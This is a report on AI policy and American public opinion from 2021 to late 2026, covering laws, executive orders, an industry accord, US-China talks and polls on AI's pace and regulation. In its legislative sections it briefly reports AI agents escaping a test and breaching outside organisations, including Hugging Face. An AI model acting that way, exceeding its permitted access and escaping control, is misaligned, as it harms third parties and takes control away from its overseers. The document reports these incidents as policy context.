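An accident can also make companies cooperate without waiting for a government. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the American nuclear industry created and paid for a private body to evaluate power plants and share the results. AI companies' promises to admit evaluators resemble this response, but the companies made them individually, while the nuclear body covered a whole industry.

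There is little evidence yet about how investors treat caution in AI. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning its six-week training delay made the news, which suggests investors didn't see the delay as a serious loss. But index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the delay may not have caused the rise.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where a dangerous product harms its own customers and they know which company to blame, and weaker where it harms outsiders. The organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 had not chosen to take part in the tests, and the developers' customers had little reason to leave if their own service still worked.

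## Public records: how politicians took up AI from 2021 to 2026

Until 2023, politicians who wrote rules for AI mostly worried about discrimination, surveillance and faulty products. That year, researchers and company heads persuaded many of them to consider a larger danger, that people might lose control of advanced systems as competing companies hurried to build them. Politicians have paid more attention to AI since then, but much of it has gone to winning the competition. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on frontier models.

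### From faulty products to extinction

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It wanted to ban a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to make companies test and document systems for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and border control. Companies with chatbots would only have to tell people they were talking to a machine. The Commission wanted both to protect safety and fundamental rights and to create a single set of rules so that companies could sell AI throughout the EU. The proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, because it regulated each system according to its intended use.

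The US Congress had started with a different concern, keeping the country in the lead in AI. Its National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* dates to 1 January 2021, organised federal support for research with that aim.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A single model could now write a poem, a cover letter or a computer program, so a law organised by use no longer fitted the product very well. European lawmakers spent much of 2023 arguing about what to add to the law.

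On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They thought AI laboratories were in an out-of-control race, and asked all of them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. This was close to the argument for a common rule, since the pause had to include every key developer and be verifiable by outsiders. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

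Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He proposed independent audits and a new agency that would license models above some level of capability. The senators asked him about jobs, elections and copyright, and several said Congress had acted too late on social media. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

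Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and leading academics signed it. The statement proposed no policy, which probably made it easier to sign. It still made extinction from AI a respectable subject for ministers.

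President Biden first obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies in July and September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). His Executive Order 14110 of 30 October then required any company using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to train a model to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests. The order also covered discrimination, privacy, workers and the recruitment of foreign AI experts. It did not limit how fast companies could develop frontier models.

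Britain opened the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park two days later. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Vice President Kamala Harris, who represented the United States, argued in a speech in London that harms people were already suffering deserved as much attention.

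Harris combined caution with competition in her *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (2025), where she recalled the summit and welcomed an order to build data centres. She said her vision of AI in the public interest made it imperative that the United States "remain the global leader on AI".

### A law in Europe and a veto in California

The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. By then it covered general-purpose models. If a developer uses more than 10^25 operations to train one, a tenth of Biden's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

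These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. American rivals therefore face the same requirements in Europe, which makes the Act one of the closest things to a common rule that any government has adopted. It is less clear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

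Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Poll results on the bill depended heavily on the wording, so they didn't settle what Californians wanted.

Newsom's objection resembles Montgomery's. It is strongest for harms that depend on how people use a model and weaker for dangers that arise during development, as OpenAI's escaped agents later showed. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It doesn't require the audits or the shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required.

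### The turn to competition

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which, according to the Benton Institute's summary, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence dominance". His AI Action Plan followed in July. In a 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House described the plan as a call to remove onerous regulations and called Biden's policies "overreaching and harmful".

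The focus of the international summits also changed. Britain had held an AI Safety Summit, but France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and leaders there talked much more about investment, jobs and access to the technology. Vice President JD Vance told them he had come to discuss the opportunities of AI, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

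Some in Congress wanted to stop the states from regulating AI as well. The House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The margin overstates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Many opponents were also more concerned about children, musicians or states' rights than about frontier models.

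Elsewhere, the EU's first bans took effect that year, and Japan, South Korea and Italy passed national AI laws. The *AI Index Report*, an annual survey of AI by Stanford University's HAI institute, said governments had acted on AI "but not in the same direction".

### What the counts can show

Politicians certainly talk about AI more than they did. Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries rose by 21% in 2024 and have grown more than ninefold since 2016, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of the AI Index. American states also passed far more laws:

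| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in 75 countries' legislatures (AI Index) | 1,557 | 1,889 | no figure |
| US state AI laws (AI Index) | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| US state AI laws (MultiState.ai) | no figure | 99 | 144 |
| US state AI bills introduced (MultiState.ai) | no figure | 634 | 1,208 |

*AI policy*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, takes the figure of 150 from the 2026 AI Index. The figure counts bills that legislatures passed, so it may not match the earlier figures exactly. In 2020 there were fewer than ten such bills.

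The last two rows come from *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by the tracking service MultiState.ai. From 2024 to 2025, the number of bills introduced almost doubled while the number of laws rose by 45%, so the share of bills that became law fell from about 16% to 12%.

The counts also vary by source. For 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, found 1,134 state bills and 131 laws. For 2024, the AI Index counted about a third more laws than MultiState.ai. The organisations presumably define "AI-related" differently, so growth within one series is more reliable than a comparison between two.

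Congress has passed far fewer AI laws than the states. The United States adopted 25 national AI laws from 2016 to 2025, an average of 2.5 a year, while the states now pass well over a hundred a year. The national total was still the highest of any G20 country, ahead of South Korea's 17.

A count of AI laws includes those that promote AI as well as those that restrict it, so a larger number doesn't mean more caution. Japan's 2025 law, for example, mainly promotes AI research and use. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that US federal policy moved towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported that the dozens of bills before Congress in September 2026 included some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Governments also spent heavily.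 The earlier AI Index chapter lists a $47.5 billion Chinese semiconductor fund and a French commitment of $117 billion to AI infrastructure.

To measure concern about safety, researchers would have to classify the aims of each speaker and law, but even a simple comparison of documents is informative. The title of Biden's order began with "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy". Trump's main order on frontier models, from June 2026, discusses security at length but never uses the word "safety".

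In September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Anyone counting mentions of AI after that date will miss some official ones if they search only for the old term.

### Who may regulate

After the Senate rejected the moratorium, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to restrain the states. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The order began a year of attempts to preempt state laws, meaning to override them with national rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the dispute.

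The administration opposed Republican bills too. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator in the Republican primary.

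In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the rewrite removed important safety and testing requirements. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

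None of these federal steps was a statute, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued that neither the president nor the commission had the power to cancel state laws. Congress does have that power, and in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft.

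The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those duties were the core of Fiefia's bill and of much state legislation on frontier models.

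On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that they would override only weaker state rules. For example, if Congress required an audit every two years, Illinois could still require one every year. The bill as first written would have blocked a new Illinois rule of this kind.

Both versions would bind every large developer to the same minimum, which matters for the argument from the alignment tax. They differ if that minimum is too low, because with a floor, a single strict state could raise the standard in practice for the whole country. Few companies would want to build a separate frontier model for one state. Many safety advocates want this outcome, which industry fears.

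Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said at a panel on 1 December that conflicting state rules burden small companies most. He gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. CCIA's economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

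Fiefia replied that states can try different approaches and that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and child safety, fraud and deepfakes to the states. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give companies less reason to object to a patchwork of state laws and states less reason to add to it.

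### Audits by promise and by law

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was his administration's first attempt to examine frontier models before their release. It directed the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models had advanced hacking abilities. Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

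A 30-day wait would be a modest alignment tax, but a developer can decline to wait. The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, which Altman had asked the Senate to adopt three years earlier.

White House officials met the leading AI companies again on 4 August to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept its rulebook private and that smaller developers complained. A rule that only established companies can read gives them an advantage, whether or not it improves safety.

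On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them from hacking in unintended ways.
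2. **An internal team** to check that these controls work and fix any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** to oversee this work and receive the reports.

The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits the companies to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models. It therefore covers more than hacking by outsiders, the main subject of the June order. The text also says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

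Under the accord, the companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common testing method, and the signatories are left to agree on standards at regular meetings. Those meetings carry an antitrust risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed suits over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

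Biden had also used voluntary commitments. By 2026, though, several governments had gone further. Illinois now requires safety audits of AI developers, and new California laws set up a process for validating AI auditors. These laws address a weakness in the accord, because an audit reassures rivals and the public only if they have reason to trust the auditor.

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied for a year when the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Unlike a voluntary accord, these fines give developers a financial reason to comply even if their rivals don't.

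### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to a channel for AI safety at the same meeting.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, explained the plan on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments would warn each other directly about serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Bessent said they would also keep competing and should have no illusions about their differences.

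When Xi and Trump next met, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there the same day that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

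An incident channel would reveal accidents, and shared testing methods would make the two countries' results easier to compare. But neither would require a government to disclose how capable its companies' internal models are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual restraint depends on that information. The dialogue may reduce misunderstandings in a crisis, but it doesn't yet give either country much assurance that the other has slowed down.

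### The bills before the next Congress

OpenAI disclosed its agents' breach of the AI platform Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and the FRONTIER Act was introduced the same day. In August, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, tried to add AI containment requirements to the FRONTIER Act because of the breach, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

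The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

As written, the bill might not have covered the breach itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to systems offered to other parties and to incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

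Trahan's proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act would partly cover what companies do with their models before release. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not yet agreed to them. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, so she may be able to advance the bill in the House without him, but Trump could still veto it.

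Members of both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Support also grew in both parties that month for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, following a scandal at Nvidia. Such limits might slow a foreign rival, so American developers would lose less by being cautious, but the limits don't require them to be more careful.

Senator Bernie Sanders called for treating AI development as a national emergency and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Most of the leading proposals are much more modest and concern safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports and transparency. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on which of these could become law, or on whether they should override state laws.

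## Opinion polls: what Americans say about the pace of AI and its regulation

In 2026 polls by four organisations, between 60% and 71% of Americans said AI is moving too fast. Most also wanted more regulation, but very few wanted to stop AI altogether.

Advocates and journalists often merge four different attitudes:

- worry about what AI will do;
- a sense that AI is moving too fast;
- support for regulation;
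- support for a pause or a ban.

Someone can hold any one of these views without the others. A translator may worry that AI will take her job but see no way for a government to prevent it. A voter may want a law against fake political ads without caring how quickly companies train new models.

### The pace of AI

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, sponsored an early poll on the pace of AI, for which the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,001 people in August 2023. Vox reported that 72% wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

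By 2026, news organisations and universities were asking similar questions. Fox News (2026) asked voters about the use of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and two Economist/YouGov polls (2026) covered its general progress. Quinnipiac University asked people whether AI had moved faster than they expected (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two more polls followed in September, one described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and one by AP-NORC, a joint centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises the AP-NORC results.

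Questions in quotation marks are in the pollster's exact words, and the others are paraphrases.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, via Vox | August 2023 | 1,001 people | Whether to slow down or speed up AI development | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News | 23–26 January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI in the US is moving too quickly | 60% too quickly, about 30% right pace, 6% too slowly |
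| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults | "Is the pace of AI development moving faster than you expected ...?" | 51% faster, 38% about as fast, 8% not as fast |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | 1,549 adult citizens | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | 71% too fast, 27% right pace, 2% too slowly |
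| Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | 1,604 adult citizens | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 65% too quickly, 22% about right, 1% too slowly, 12% don't know |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | People preferred slowing it down; very few wanted to stop it |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

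Quinnipiac's question measures whether the pace of AI surprised people, not whether they disapprove of it. Someone who had expected little from AI and is delighted with it would also answer "faster". Its 51% therefore doesn't conflict with the higher figures in the other polls.

The two Economist/YouGov polls show how much the choice of answers matters. The first offered three answers. The second, three weeks later, also offered "don't know", and 12% of people chose it. The share who thought AI was moving too fast fell from 71% to 65%, but among people who gave an opinion it was

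65 ÷ (65 + 22 + 1) = 74%

So the lower figure probably reflects the new wording, not a more relaxed public. The same calculation gives 75% for Pew, which also let people say they weren't sure, and 65% for AP-NORC, where almost everyone gave an opinion. Although Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% are nearly identical, many more people told AP-NORC that the pace was about right. Some of them might have said they were unsure in Pew's survey.

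The AI Policy Institute asked what should happen next, which is closer to a policy question. Ipsos did the same in a March 2026 poll, and 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to a memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). Statements like this tend to inflate support, because some people agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them.

### How accurate the polls are

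A poll's margin of error describes how far its result might stray from the truth by chance. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin is at most about

0.98 × √(design effect ÷ number of people)

The design effect is the precision a pollster loses by counting some people's answers more than others, so that the sample matches the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68, so the margin is

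0.98 × √(1.68 ÷ 1,330) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of about 790 people would have been just as precise. Chance could turn 64% into 61%, but it is very unlikely to turn a minority into a majority of that size.

The margin of error covers only chance, not bias in who ends up in the sample. YouGov (2026) selects people from an opt-in panel, whose members volunteered to take surveys. A pollster can correct for the panel's age and education by weighting, but not for traits it hasn't measured, such as comfort with technology. AP-NORC, Pew and Annenberg recruit their panels at random instead. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, and Fox News draws names from a national file of voters.

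YouGov polls volunteers, while Pew polls a randomly selected panel. When both offered an undecided option, 65% of YouGov's respondents and 63% of Pew's thought AI was advancing too quickly. The similar results suggest that YouGov's volunteers don't have unusual views about the pace of AI, but they are not conclusive, because people who refuse all surveys are missing from both.

Some people on paid panels also click through surveys without reading them. When the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels in June 2026, it weighted their answers partly by whether they had passed attention checks, which are questions designed to catch this behavior (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

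A sponsor can influence a poll more easily than a panel can, because the sponsor chooses the questions and decides which answers to publish. The AI Policy Institute wanted to show support for caution, and its 2023 sample was only 7% Hispanic, well below the Hispanic share of the population. Still, pollsters without its agenda later found results fairly close to its 72% figure. Polls deserve the most suspicion when no independent pollster has reproduced their main result.

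### Party and age

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. If each party made up about a third of the sample, the margin of error would be about 5 points for each party and about 7 for the gap between them, so the 22-point gap is much too large to be due to chance.

Other polls found smaller gaps in the same direction. In early May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). In the poll three weeks later, the figures were 71% and 66% (YouGov, 2026). These smaller gaps could be partly due to chance, but majorities of both parties gave this answer in all three polls.

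The party gap may have widened over the summer as Trump argued against slowing AI down, or AP-NORC's question may divide the parties more than YouGov's. One pollster would have to repeat the same question to tell these explanations apart.

Differences by age are less consistent. AP-NORC found more concern about the speed of AI among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. YouGov found the opposite in May, when 64% of people under 30 and 79% of those aged 65 or over thought AI was moving too fast. In an earlier Fox News poll, older voters were also more likely to say this. We therefore can't say which generation most wants AI to slow down.

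### What people worry about

The share of Americans who are worried about AI depends on how pollsters define worry. Quinnipiac found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned, but only 38% were very concerned. Pew uses a stricter test, asking whether people are more concerned than excited, and 52% said they were in June 2026. People can be both concerned and excited, and 35% in Quinnipiac's poll were at least somewhat excited.

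In a YouGov (2026) poll that let people choose several feelings from a list, 54% said advances in AI made them feel cautious and 47% said concerned. Some polls group fear, doubt and prudence together as worry.

Jobs are one of the biggest worries. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Quinnipiac's figure was 70%, but only 30% of the employed people it polled were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

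The argument from the alignment tax doesn't clearly apply to job losses, because a perfectly aligned AI system could still replace a lorry driver, and might do the job more reliably than a misaligned one.

Other worries bear more directly on the alignment tax argument. Most people in the CBS News poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that someone would use the models to do harm. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. A similar share wanted the government to protect workers.

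In the second Economist/YouGov poll, 22% agreed that everyone on earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, half disagreed, and 28% weren't sure. But people can want humans to stay in control of AI without believing that a loss of control would kill everyone.

### Support for regulation

The demand for more regulation appears in polls with quite different questions. The main results come from Quinnipiac, the Annenberg survey described in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), and a May poll by Fox News (2026):

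| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 65% "too little", 26% "about the right amount", 8% "too much" |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults | Whether the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI | 74% not enough, 13% enough |
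| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | How urgent it is for the federal government to address AI regulation | 40% extremely urgent, 37% very urgent |

Annenberg's 65% is the most informative of these figures because its respondents could also say that the government had done too much. Quinnipiac's options didn't separate people who wanted less regulation from those who were content with the current amount. The Fox News question measures urgency, and in principle someone could think it urgent to remove bad rules.

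Annenberg also found that 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for more regulation at 66%, with 12% wanting less. Support was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents. Independents were close to Democrats in Annenberg's poll but below Republicans in Navigator's, perhaps because the pollsters define independents differently. Annenberg counts people who lean towards a party as members of it.

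Some people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative effect. The very positive group included only about 90 people, so its margin of error is roughly 13 points.

All these questions share a weakness, which is that "regulation" can mean many different things. Many popular rules concern the use of AI rather than its development. For example, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 76% of Americans want employers to disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or job applicants. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% wanted to ban AI-generated images and audio from political adverts, and another 45% wanted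 advertisers to disclose them. None of these rules would affect a race to build more capable models.

In a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 65% of voters supported requiring developers to show that advanced models are safe before releasing them, while 11% opposed it, according to Vox. The requirement would apply to all competing developers. But they would only have to meet it before release, so it might miss accidents during training or internal use, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents.

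Americans are also divided about who should be responsible for regulating AI. In the Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead. In the Fox News poll, 54% thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said this about the federal government and 39% about state governments. Respondents could give this answer for more than one of the three, so those who supported a government role could also support one for the industry.

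A Fox News poll found voters almost evenly split on coordinating with other countries, with 51% in favour and 49% wanting the United States to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. If foreign competition is part of the reason companies hurry, a national rule would need an international agreement to work, and many people who support the rule may not support the agreement.

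### Support for a pause or a ban

Support for a pause depends on what the pause involves. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for one, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe.

In the CBS News poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. That is compatible with support for a pause until AI is safe, because such a pause, unlike a complete stop, sounds temporary. But the safety condition hides a lot of disagreement about how long the pause would last. Someone who thinks developers could prove their systems safe in a month might support it as a short delay, while someone who thinks they never could might support it as something close to a ban.

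The Future of Life Institute also has an interest in finding support for the policy it campaigns for. The evidence that Americans would accept a pause is therefore weaker than the evidence that they think AI is moving too fast.

Competition with China and hopes for scientific progress help explain the reluctance to stop AI development. CBS News found that most people wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and many expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research, though only 17% expected its overall effect on the country to be positive. People who expect these medical benefits have a reason to prefer delaying AI to banning it.

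### Distrust of companies, government and parties

Most Americans do not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. In a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 82% of voters said they didn't. In a 2025 poll by the advocacy group Demand Progress, published as *National AI Toplines*, 70% of likely voters did not trust the companies to give safety enough priority, and 12% did. Majorities of both Republicans (58%) and Democrats (78%) shared this distrust. The two polls asked different questions, so the difference between 82% and 70% doesn't mean that trust has grown.

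Both sponsors wanted more regulation, but independent pollsters have found similar attitudes. In a CBS News poll, people tended to say that companies wouldn't manage AI responsibly by themselves. Quinnipiac found that 76% thought businesses weren't open enough about their use of AI.

Many Americans distrust the government on AI as well as AI companies. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and 36% had at least some. These views have changed little since 2023, under both Biden and Trump, so they aren't just a judgement on one president. MAGA supporters were more hopeful, with 57% expressing confidence.

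People can want the government to do more while doubting that it will do it well. A resident may want more policing and still think the local police are incompetent. But politicians may find it harder to keep public support for a rule if voters already expect them to enforce it badly.

Neither party has won people's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, while most of the rest trusted them equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would do better. Most adults (67%) disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, while 31% approved.

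An April poll by Fox News (2026) gives a different impression, with 51% of voters preferring the Democrats on AI and 46% the Republicans. Nearly everyone in that poll chose a party, but when AP-NORC also offered "neither", that was the most popular answer. The Fox News result therefore probably includes many people with only a slight preference.

Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside the government and the AI industry to regulate AI. This suggests that outside audits might be popular, though perhaps not if companies choose their own auditors, as they do under the White House accord.

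### How opinion has changed since 2021

Only repeated questions from the same pollster can show a trend, because different questions produce different numbers even in the same month. Pew has asked the longest series. Since 2021, it has asked adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The last two columns show the share who were more concerned in two age groups:

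| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has barely moved since. But from 2023 to 2026, it rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

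Pew interviewed everyone online until June 2024 and has since interviewed some people by telephone (Pew Research Center, 2026). This change could slightly affect the later figures, but it can't explain a jump that happened before it.

Other pollsters have recorded more change recently. In research with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Rutgers reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI grew from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

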